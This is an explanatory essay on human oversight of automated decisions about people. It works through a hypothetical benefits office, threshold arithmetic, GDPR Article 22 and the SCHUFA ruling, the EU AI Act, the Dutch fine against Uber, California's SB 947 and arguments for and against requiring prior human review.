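# Human oversight as a condition of automated decision-making: what clear guidelines would need to contain

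## What automated decisions and human oversight are

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system produces, such as whether to grant them a pension, a loan, a job interview or a hospital bed. The system may follow fixed rules or use a model that has learned from past cases. Human oversight means monitoring such a system, judging its outputs and being able to change or stop them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines it similarly. That paper comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Many laws and ethics codes allow automated decisions only if people oversee them.

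Public offices already automate decisions on a large scale. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, uses no human input to award child benefit and maternity grants or to stop unemployment allowance at the end of its term, and its letters tell recipients that the decision was automated. According to Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), an English translation of a Finnish news bulletin, machines made about 20 percent of Kela's decisions as of February 2026, and a new system worth almost 600 million euros should raise that to about 80 percent. Automation is attractive for its speed and its consistency, since software applies the same rule to every claim, while two officials may apply it differently.

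A hypothetical benefits office uses a system bought from a software company to decide 100,000 claims a year. The system gets 5 percent of them wrong, so 5,000 people a year wrongly go without money or wrongly receive it. Under the EU's AI Act, the company is the provider and the office, which uses the system, is the deployer.

The error rate is plausible. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* gives the national error rate in US food assistance for fiscal year 2025 as 10.62 percent, though that figure measures overpayments and underpayments rather than decisions. The office is plausible too. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar*, Hogan (2026) reported that employees of the US veterans' agency said a tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits.

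### From data to action

A claim at this office goes through four steps: data, score, threshold, action.

The data consist only of what the claim form and the official registers contain. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives an example of what a form can miss. An automated system for determining who qualified for a state-provided caregiver had a field about foot problems. An assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. Any official who met the claimant would have seen that the answer, though true, was useless for judging their need for care.

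Agencies can turn data into a score in several ways. Many put their written rules into code, and the "score" is then a yes or no. Kela uses only this method, without machine learning, and automates only cases it regards as indisputable. An office whose officials have relied on their own judgment instead of written rules might train a model to copy their past decisions. Or it might search old records for patterns that predict an outcome, such as whether a claim later proved unfounded, and make new rules from those patterns. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish these methods because they go wrong in different ways. When coding rules, a programmer can misread the policy, or have to guess what a vague clause means and so end up making policy. A model that copies past judgments also copies their faults, and a prediction about one person based on other people's histories always has some margin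 of error.

Suppose the invented office uses prediction, and its system gives each claim a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the claimant is entitled to the money. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, separates estimating the chance of rain from deciding whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, the office must choose a cut-off to turn each score into a decision, and where to put it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

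Suppose that refusing an entitled person does harm *a*, and paying someone who is not entitled does harm *b*. If a claimant's score *p* is the probability that they are entitled, refusing has an expected harm of *p* × *a* and paying has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *b*. Refusing does less expected harm only when *p* is below *b* / (*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, this threshold is 1/2. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, it drops to 1/6, and if a wrongful payment is five times as bad, it rises to 5/6. An office using the 1/6 threshold would therefore pay a claimant who scores 0.6, while an office using the 5/6 threshold would refuse the same claimant on the same evidence.

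No amount of data can settle which office is right. But an office can choose a threshold without noticing, because the software defaults to 0.5. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is most likely not the best one for the task. Its example uses German credit data in which mistaking a bad risk for a good one costs five times as much as the opposite mistake.

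The action, such as a payment or a letter, comes next. In practice, the steps can run together so smoothly that nobody at the organisation feels they are making a decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, describes such an insurer in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026). The insurer's software reads drivers' social media posts, sorts the drivers into "safe" and "unsafe", converts the label into a risk score and bases the premium on the score. The ICO proposes a broad meaning of "decision" that would cover such cases. According to the law firm Wiggin, it includes any conclusion reached after analysis that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights.

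### Where people come in

People can enter this chain at five points. The points differ in whether anyone can still help the claimant whose case it is.

| Point of entry | What a person does at the benefits office | Effect on the individual claim |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chooses the data, the rules and the threshold | None directly; shapes every later decision |
| Before each decision | Approves or rejects the proposed outcome | Can change it before it takes effect |
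| During operation | Watches decisions as they come and holds back odd ones, or stops the system | Can change it, if the person notices in time |
| On appeal | Looks again at a claim after a complaint | Can reverse it, but only for people who complain |
| Later audit | Checks a sample of past decisions and corrects the system | Usually none; improves later decisions |

The officials who choose the threshold have more influence over the 5,000 errors than any caseworker will, but they do this work long before there is a decision about any particular person, and they never look at a claim. For that reason, the ICO holds in *Meaningful human involvement* that design work alone does not give a person a meaningful part in a decision. The EDPS likewise considers supervision during operation the most consequential kind, because the person can still step in before the output takes effect.

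An office can place oversight at more than one point. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers. One person corrects single outputs as they appear, another tracks the totals over weeks and can retrain or redesign the system, and a compliance officer enforces the law and the contract. The caseworker who stops one bad refusal and the analyst who finds that refusals in one district have doubled cannot do each other's jobs, because they need different information and powers.

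### Deciding, and helping someone decide

A decision is solely automated if no person has a meaningful part in it before it takes effect. A decision-support system gives a score or recommendation to a person who formally decides. The distinction can affect which rules apply. UK rules on automated decisions, for example, cover only decisions that are both solely automated and significant, meaning that they have legal or similarly weighty effects on the person concerned.

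To judge whether a person's involvement in a decision is meaningful, the ICO asks whether the person can really influence the decision before the organisation applies it, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The answer doesn't depend on what the software is called. When the ICO examined how employers used automated recruitment tools, most employers believed they had bought decision support, but the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated decisions.

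In one of the ICO's cases, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the hiring manager can read every candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, reviews some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. According to the ICO's analysis, the rejections of the red candidates are solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button, while a successful candidate in the same round gets proper human consideration.

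So the invented office could have a caseworker click on each of its 100,000 claims and still be deciding most of them by machine. The EDPS recommends that deployers treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. That seems the safer default, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. If the office wrongly assumes that its staff aren't exercising judgment, it only takes extra care, while the opposite mistake loses a safeguard.

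### Approving and monitoring

A person with a real part in the process can have one of two different roles, which engineers and lawyers loosely call being "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use a causal test to distinguish them. A person is in the loop if no decision can take effect without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if decisions take effect by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them.

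Requiring a person to approve decisions can look the same to an observer as letting her veto them. In a benefits office, for example, a caseworker might have to approve each proposed decision before a letter goes out, or all the letters might go out at six o'clock except those she has stopped. If she is off sick, claims pile up under the first arrangement, but the letters still go out under the second. Baum and Laux criticize an influential scale of automation for treating the move from required approval to a time-limited veto as just another increase in machine authority, when it gives the person a different kind of role.

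A compulsory sign-off is a gate even if it has become routine, because nothing happens without it. Live supervision differs from later review in whether someone can still stop a decision before it reaches the claimant, not in how much time has passed. For example, if the office holds a week's decisions until someone has looked through them, that person can still stop a wrong refusal.

Many systems mix the roles. A provider can build in deferral, so that the system passes a case to a person when the case falls outside the system's limits or the system's confidence is low. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that passes on claims where income records conflict with what the claimant declared. It also cautions that a system without an explicit deferral mechanism might not pass on any cases, even when its uncertainty is high. In an office that uses deferral, the same caseworker is a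 gate for the unclear claims and at most a switch for the rest.

Baum and Laux think a person who can monitor an automated process and step in effectively may protect people better than one who must approve each decision but does it poorly. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for the on-the-loop role because, they argue, a person who must act for the process to run is part of it and lacks the distance to supervise it. Common usage is broader and counts a caseworker who actually judges each claim as overseeing the system, but their worry about distance is sound. They accept that one person may have to hold both roles, and then want someone further from the daily work to check the overall results.

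A separate question is where the person's judgment comes from. A judge who reads a risk score alongside the case file could have formed a view without the score, whereas a surgeon who sees tissue through an augmented-reality display could not have formed the same view without the machine. A caseworker may begin like the judge but, after years of seeing claims already sorted by score, come to depend on the score as the surgeon depends on the display. She is then less able to tell when the system is wrong.

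### What a guideline has to settle

A guideline on automated decisions, such as those at the benefits office, has to specify what machines may decide, what human checks the deployer must provide, and how people should anticipate and report unintended harm.

An overall error rate of 5 percent can hide large differences between kinds of claim. Suppose that of 100,000 claims, 90,000 are routine and the system gets 2 percent of them wrong, which makes 1,800 errors. The other 10,000 require judgment, such as whether a family is in hardship, and the system gets 32 percent of those wrong, which makes 3,200 errors and brings the total to 5,000. A rule that left the judgment cases to officials would remove nearly two thirds of the system's errors and still let it decide nine tenths of the claims, though officials would make some mistakes of their own. Finnish law has a rule of roughly this kind. According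 to Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive, the benefits agency Kela may not fully automate discretionary benefits such as social assistance. Yet Kela does automatically refuse social assistance to some applicants who have not sent in their bank statements, so a rule may have to separate decisions that can be automated from those that cannot within a single benefit.

Checking 100,000 claims a year means checking 400 per working day, of which about 20 are wrong. One reviewer working eight hours a day would have 72 seconds for each claim, while five sharing the work would have six minutes. Both arrangements satisfy a guideline that requires only "a human in the loop", but they are unlikely to catch the same number of errors.

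The last requirement concerns patterns of error that no single reviewer can see. The 5,000 errors might be unrelated, or they might be one mistake made 5,000 times, about people who are paid weekly when the system is designed for monthly figures. A reviewer who sees a few such claims a day may think each is a one-off. Someone can find the pattern by asking before launch whose earnings would not fit the form. Someone can also find it by counting the errors afterwards, and should have a duty to report the count to people who can act on it.

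People who agree that a guideline must cover all this still disagree about what the main protection should be. Some hold that a person must check every significant decision before it takes effect. Others would let the machine decide if the people affected know about it and can appeal the result to a person. Others would require the institution to show that its system and checks work, and to answer for the harm when they fail. Some also think that machines should never make certain decisions, however good the checks are.

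## The view that a person must check significant decisions first

Some people have long demanded that a person look at any significant decision before it takes effect. They needn't believe that officials make fewer mistakes than software. They can grant that the invented benefits office would get 5 percent of its claims wrong either way, and still want a caseworker to see each refusal before the letter goes out. They think the caseworker does something for the claimant that even a more accurate system would not do.

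### What a person adds

For one thing, she can hear what the data leave out, as with the amputee whose form recorded no foot problems. Before the claimant has lost anything, she can ask whether there is anything else she should know. A family that wins its appeal after three months has still gone without the money for that time. Conversational AI systems can now ask the same question and make sense of many answers, so this argument for requiring a person is weaker than it used to be. It still counts against any system that decides from the form alone, as the invented office's system does.

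The caseworker also has to answer for her decisions. A claimant, a manager or a judge can ask her why she refused a claim, and she knows this when she refuses it. Software faces no consequences for being wrong. Andrew Clark's *Humans in the Loop*, an online summary of the roles people play in automated systems, lists accountability as one of them. It also describes a cynical version, in which an organisation keeps a person in the process to absorb the blame.

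The argument from dignity depends least on results. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, describes the European rule as protecting people from becoming the "mere object" of a machine's decision. The phrase echoes German constitutional law, in which the state violates a person's dignity by treating them as a mere object of its actions. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) describes how European law on automated data processing developed a right to human involvement to protect the dignity of the person concerned, while American law tended to favour full automation as fair and objective. France's data protection law of 1978 already forbade officials and companies to judge someone's behaviour solely by an automated profile.

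The argument is roughly that refusing someone a loan as unreliable, or dismissing a worker for being slow, is a judgment on that person. Anyone who judges a person owes them some attention as an individual who may have had reasons for what they did. A decision based on a score lacks this attention, even if the outcome is right, because the score is calculated by putting the person in a group and assuming they will act as others in the group have acted.

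But people may not owe each other this attention in every official dealing. A clerk who reads an entitlement off an income table gives the claimant little more attention than a computer would, and Kela does not seem to insult new parents by granting them child benefit without anyone reading their names. The clerk can at least stop and consider the claimant's case when something seems wrong, but that is a point about hearing people rather than about dignity. The dignity argument is most convincing for refusals and for decisions that assess someone's behaviour, which were the subject of the French law of 1978.

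Some later writers start from autonomy instead. Bhorat, in the magazine Noema, defends a right to freedom from automation partly because automated systems could erode people's ability to make decisions for themselves. This argument extends the concern from people subject to automated decisions to everyone who comes to depend on such systems, including officials.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known legal expression of the view is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It begins by prohibiting decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and that have legal effects on the person or affect them to a similar degree. Automated processing includes profiling, the automated evaluation of things like someone's reliability, health or performance at work. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic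 refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even though it is worded as a "right not to be subject" to them. An organisation can therefore break the prohibition even if nobody complains. By default, then, a person reviews the decision before it becomes final, as Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*.

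There are three exceptions. An organisation may make a solely automated significant decision if:

1. the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
2. EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards; or
3. the person has given explicit consent.

The benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and people who need the money to pay their rent are hardly free to refuse consent. The office would therefore need a law that allows it to decide claims without a person checking them first.

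Each exception requires safeguards. Under the first and third, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that creates an exception must provide its own safeguards, and the CJEU reads this as requiring at least the same three rights, along with measures to keep errors low and prevent discrimination. An organisation can base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest grounded in law, and in both cases must provide safeguards.

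Under the prohibition, someone reviews the decision first. Under an exception, someone reviews it only afterwards, and under the contract and consent exceptions often only if the person affected asks. So the law that supporters of prior review cite most often doesn't require it when an exception applies. The right to ask is also little use to people who don't know they have it. A survey by the Dutch data protection authority found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

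Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed recasting it as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal would have let an organisation rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the same decision. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the European digital-rights network EDRi welcomed a compromise text, circulating among the member states in early 2026, that appeared to drop this change.

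### When a score is already the decision

A lender can easily involve an employee after a credit score is produced and before a loan is refused. The issue in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA case, was whether this takes the decision outside Article 22.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders an estimate of how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It refused to disclose which factors it had counted and how heavily, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act. OQ then went to the administrative court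 in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The court considered the three conditions in turn. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. A computer had produced the score, so the processing was solely automated. On the third condition, the effect on the person, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The court concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a "determining role" in whether the bank lends.

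The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of the logic behind her score. The bank might owe her one but generally couldn't give it, because it didn't know how the score worked. After the ruling, SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law supplied a valid one, since the German rules covered the use of scores but not their production.

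For supporters of prior review, the ruling closes an obvious loophole. The score still counts as a decision if a bank employee turns down everyone who scores low. But the ruling depends on how heavily the bank relies on the score, and the court set no figure. A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 low scorers is clearly covered, while one that refuses 60 after reading their files probably isn't. The ruling therefore gives lenders a reason to look at other evidence, which is what supporters of prior review want.

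The judgment applies well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* summarises an opinion on what it meant for AI, which Hamburg's data protection commissioner issued the same day. The commissioner noted that organisations often use AI systems as lenders use credit agencies, to prepare decisions that somebody else formally takes. If the invented office bought its scores from a company and almost always followed them, the company could count as the one making the decisions.

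### What the AI Act adds

Levitina points out that the GDPR makes organisations provide human involvement but imposes few requirements on its quality. The EU's AI Act goes further for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, education and public benefits.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its outputs correctly, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. At the benefits office, the software company would have to build the override, and the office would have to find and train somebody fit to use it.

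Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Someone who monitors the system and can step in may be enough. The exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, where the Act requires more than most supporters of prior review ask for. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it, unless the law treats this as disproportionate in fields such as policing or border control.

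These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as employment, and a year later for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. A 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the delay was meant to allow time for technical standards and support measures. The firm adds that systems already in service by the new dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, and that the position of public authorities is unclear. An employer that installs a scoring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never be subject to the high-risk duties.

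Mayer Brown also describes draft guidelines that resemble the SCHUFA ruling. A system that only performs a preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk class. Pointing an official to the relevant documents could count as preparatory, but recommending an outcome would not, even if the official makes the final decision.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

Until those dates, Article 22 remains the main EU-wide rule on human review, and breaking it can lead to large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software cut off drivers' access to the platform.

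The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of a group of Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* puts the number of drivers at 171. The Dutch regulator, the AP, took the lead because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The AP had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

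The new decision concerned practices from 2018 to 2022. Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. Low ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. The AP found what the CNIL called a "complete absence of human intervention", and that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

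A driver who takes a longer route may be avoiding an accident, and a person reviewing the decision might find this out by asking the driver. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, stressed the loss of income "from one moment to the next" and said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first.

Uber rejects much of this. Its spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a suspension (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The company said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. It also said the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly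 $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). The AP agrees that the violations have stopped.

If a person approved each permanent deactivation and had a meaningful part in the decision, the most serious finding fails. How long the suspensions lasted bears on whether their effects were significant enough for Article 22 to apply, although a few days without income can matter a good deal to someone who lives on fares. The figure of 126 is relevant only to the size of the fine, and it covers a single year and leaves out everyone Uber suspended over suspected fraud.

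The fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion, against a legal maximum of 4 percent. According to Sterling, it is the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion fine Ireland imposed on Meta over data transfers. Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board noted that there was no final court decision. The appeal could well change the result, since close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced up to May 2026 has been annulled or is still being challenged, according to PPC Land. A Swiss digital-rights group, PersonalData.io, is preparing a class action for compensation.

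If the AP's findings are right, though, this was an easy case, because nobody reviewed the decisions. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) suggests that the appeal may help settle the harder question of where a system stops flagging cases for a person and starts making decisions that the person only rubber-stamps.

### California's SB 947

California legislated on this middle ground with SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It governs how employers use automated systems to discipline and dismiss employees. It covers any computational process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, if the output helps or replaces human discretion and materially affects people. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). An employer's duties depend on how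 far it relies on the system.

| Reliance on the system | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Sole | The employer may not discipline or dismiss on this basis |
| Primary | Have a person corroborate the output, and drop it if the person can't or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading; notify the employee in writing; describe the employee's own data on request |
| Less than primary | None of these duties |

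Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker as too slow. If her employer dismisses her on the flag alone, it breaks the law. If the flag is the main reason, a person must first corroborate it, and when the employer dismisses her, it must notify her that it relied primarily on a system and that a person reviewed the result. If her manager had already decided to dismiss her after months of complaints and the flag was only consistent with that decision, the employer doesn't have to provide the check or the notice.

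The statute doesn't define "solely" or "primarily", so employers have a reason to understate how much they rely on a system. The drafters partly dealt with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once the authorities show that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met the requirements.

A larger weakness of the duty to corroborate is that it lets the reviewer check the output against the data that went into it, instead of using supervisors' evaluations, personnel files or witness interviews. In the warehouse, she could open the log of scanned items, see few scans by the worker, and confirm the flag, even if the log was wrong because the worker's scanner was broken. Checking the system's own data can catch a calculation error, but it can't supply information the data leave out, and supplying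 that information was the first reason for involving a person.

Enforcement is also light compared with the GDPR. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor must bring the case. Workers can't sue under the act, according to a legal scholar quoted in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). It is also unclear whether someone like an Uber driver would benefit, because the enacted ban mentions only discipline and termination and protects only employees. An earlier version, which the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) analysed in June, also barred employers from relying solely on a system for "deactivation" decisions.

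Even so, it is a real change for American workers. While the bill was pending, the office of its author, Sen. McNerney, said it would be the first such law in the nation. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* reports that other US bills requiring a human in the loop have multiplied since 2025.

### Signing without judging

One objection to all these rules is that an employer or agency can comply by having somebody sign. SmarterArticles, a commentary site, uses Amazon as an example. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told the US labor board that its system generated warnings and terminations for unproductive warehouse workers "without input from supervisors". Amazon later denied that a system dismissed anyone, and said that supervisors could override it. Both accounts could be accurate. The fact that supervisors could override the system doesn't show how often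 they did so or what they looked at when they did.

In 2019, the researcher Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements, in which a person stamps what the machine has produced and rules written for fully automated decisions no longer apply. They also weaken the argument from accountability, because the person made answerable by signing may be the wrong one. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crushes to protect the passengers. The reviewer takes the blame for a failure that began in the design of the system.

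Legislators make such arrangements more likely when they assume a human reviewer will fix whatever the machine does badly. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Adding a person to a machine doesn't simply combine the strengths of both. It can also create new ways to fail. A post on Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that human involvement under the GDPR, the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms similarly risks being symbolic.

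Defenders of prior review can answer that the better rules already exclude token involvement. Like the ICO's test, European guidelines on Article 22 require a reviewer who can change the decision. Levitina explains that they also expect the reviewer to consider more than the system's output. A bank employee who always follows the score doesn't meet these requirements. The AP proposed in 2025 that a reviewer must have real authority to overrule the system and must use that authority when the case calls for it. Defenders can conclude that the objection shows a flaw in SB 947, which should have required evidence from outside the system, but doesn't weaken the case for prior review.

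The reply is correct but incomplete, because a regulator still has to distinguish a considered approval from an automatic one, and both leave the same click in the records. There is also evidence that even conscientious reviewers often miss a machine's errors. A false check may be worse than none for the person affected, because a worker who reads that "a human reviewed the decision" may drop a complaint she would have made against a computer.

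Much of the pressure to sign without judging comes from the workload. If a caseworker at the benefits office needed 20 minutes to read a file and telephone the claimant, 100,000 claims would take about 33,000 hours a year, or 17 full-time reviewers. If the office has to check every claim and can afford only five reviewers, they will sign without judging. If it refused 20,000 claims and checked only those in advance, three or four reviewers could do the work properly. The dignity argument, which is strongest for refusals, supports checking only those in advance, and so does the harm of going without money. However, more wrongful payments would get through, and the office would have to treat any later demand for repayment as a significant decision too.

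## The view that machines may decide if people can challenge the result

An office that can't check every claim can instead let the system decide all 100,000 and assign its caseworkers to the claimants who say the system decided wrongly. On this view, the office owes each claimant a sound decision, a way to dispute it, and a remedy if it was wrong, but not a human decision as such.

### How a compulsory check can add errors

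People who hold this view start from the flaws of human officials. A claim may wait weeks for a caseworker to open it. Two caseworkers may decide the same claim differently, and one of them may be harsher on claimants with foreign surnames. In medicine, some recent work has found that unconscious bias makes doctors less accurate than an algorithm with patients from underrepresented groups. A few legal scholars go further and propose a right to demand automation where the machine outperforms people.

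Human review can also make a fairly good system worse, because reviewers sometimes overturn right decisions. Suppose the invented office's reviewers check all 100,000 claims and correct 30 percent of the 5,000 wrong decisions, which removes 1,500 errors. They also overturn 2 percent of the 95,000 right decisions, which adds 1,900 errors. The office ends up with 5,400 errors instead of 5,000.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right decisions that they overturn. Human review reduces errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*), that is, if *c* / *f* is greater than (1 − *e*) / *e*. A more accurate system is therefore harder for reviewers to improve on. At an error rate of 5 percent, they must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, and at 1 percent, more than 99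 times as likely.

Appeals change this arithmetic because people who appeal aren't a random sample of claimants. If 40 percent of them received a wrong decision, reviewers will fix more decisions than they spoil as long as they are more than one and a half times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. An hour of a caseworker's time then does far more good on appeals than on routine checks. But this depends on people who received wrong decisions being more likely to appeal than those who received right ones.

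### Huq's argument

The best-known defence of this view is *A Right to a Human Decision*, by the legal scholar Aziz Huq. He considers four principles that might justify a general right to have a person decide, and finds that none of them does.

One argument for requiring a human decision is accuracy, but across the whole population this favours people only in the tasks they do better than machines. A second is that people have an interest in taking part and in hearing reasons. An automated process can collect evidence and give reasons, though, while an official working through files may do neither. A third argument, close to the one from dignity, is that the state ought to reason about each person individually. But officials also generalise, and a caseworker who doubts a claimant's story is usually drawing on what earlier claimants did. The last argument is harm to third parties, such as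 the residents of a district where a predictive system keeps sending the police, but having an officer approve each patrol would do little for them.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to better decisions, "whether by humans or by machines", in the words of The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He thinks the technical capabilities of predictive tools should set the limits on machine decisions. Within those limits, he thinks a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would best address most worries about fair procedure, privacy and discrimination.

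A score is calibrated if it matches how often claimants with that score turn out to be entitled. For example, about 80 percent of claimants who score 0.8 should be entitled. The office needs calibrated scores because the threshold *b* / (*a* + *b*) minimises expected harm only if the scores are accurate probabilities of entitlement.

Calibration alone guarantees less than it seems to. If 80 percent of all claimants are entitled, a system that gives everybody 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling who is entitled. A system can also be calibrated overall but badly wrong about one group. Suppose 1,000 claimants score 0.1 and 100 of them are entitled, as the score implies. They include 900 people paid monthly, of whom 45 are entitled, and 100 paid weekly, of whom 55 are entitled. An office using the 1/6 threshold refuses all 1,000, so it wrongly refuses more than half of the weekly-paid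 claimants even though the score is calibrated overall. A useful right would have to cover calibration within groups, and somebody would have to decide which groups to examine.

This is one reason why Huq distrusts individual appeals as the main remedy. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, his shorter version of the argument, gives the example of wealthy parents objecting to low grades that their children deserved. Suppose a system grades 10,000 pupils and gives 500 of them a grade that is too low. If 1,000 pupils appeal but only 50 of them have a grade that is too low, reviewers who correct 90 percent of the wrong grades and raise 10 percent of the right ones will fix 45 errors and create 95. The number of wrong grades rises to 550. If 400 of the 1,000 had a grade that was too low, the same reviewers would reduce the number to 200. Huq concludes that review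 should cover the whole tool's performance and whether it can improve, as well as single cases.

His argument is convincing against a general right to a human decision but weaker against a narrower one. Someone can think that a person should hear a worker before her employer dismisses her for dishonesty without thinking the same about child benefit, and the fact that officials generalise doesn't mean they can't also listen. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in the *Fordham Law Review*, object that human flaws don't by themselves justify handing decisions to machines. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be able to weigh, and that relying on quantifiable data changes the nature of the decision. But they also say that humans often review algorithmic output badly, which doesn't help the case for prior review.

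### What the evidence from medicine shows

How widely the argument applies depends on how often machines do better than people. Some of the most striking comparisons come from medical diagnosis. In June 2025, Microsoft announced that its AI system, MAI-DxO, had correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the physicians' rate (King and Nori, 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*).

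*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* created the test by turning 304 of the journal's cases into step-by-step exercises. The physician or AI began with a short summary and had to request everything else from a separate AI model, which had the case file and revealed findings only in answer to specific questions. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who propose possible diagnoses and choose the tests most worth their cost.

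The comparison disadvantaged the doctors. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted that the 21 physicians, who scored 19.9 percent, had no search engines, textbooks or colleagues to consult. Doctors at work have all three, so the gap in practice is probably smaller. The journal's cases are also unusually difficult, so good results on them don't yet show how well the system would handle ordinary patients.

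The study also didn't test everything this view requires. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and nobody had to take a history from a frightened or confused patient. The physicians were generalists, whereas a hospital would usually send a very hard case to a specialist. The figures count correct diagnoses and don't show whether patients could have discovered and challenged the errors in the 15 percent or more of cases that the system got wrong.

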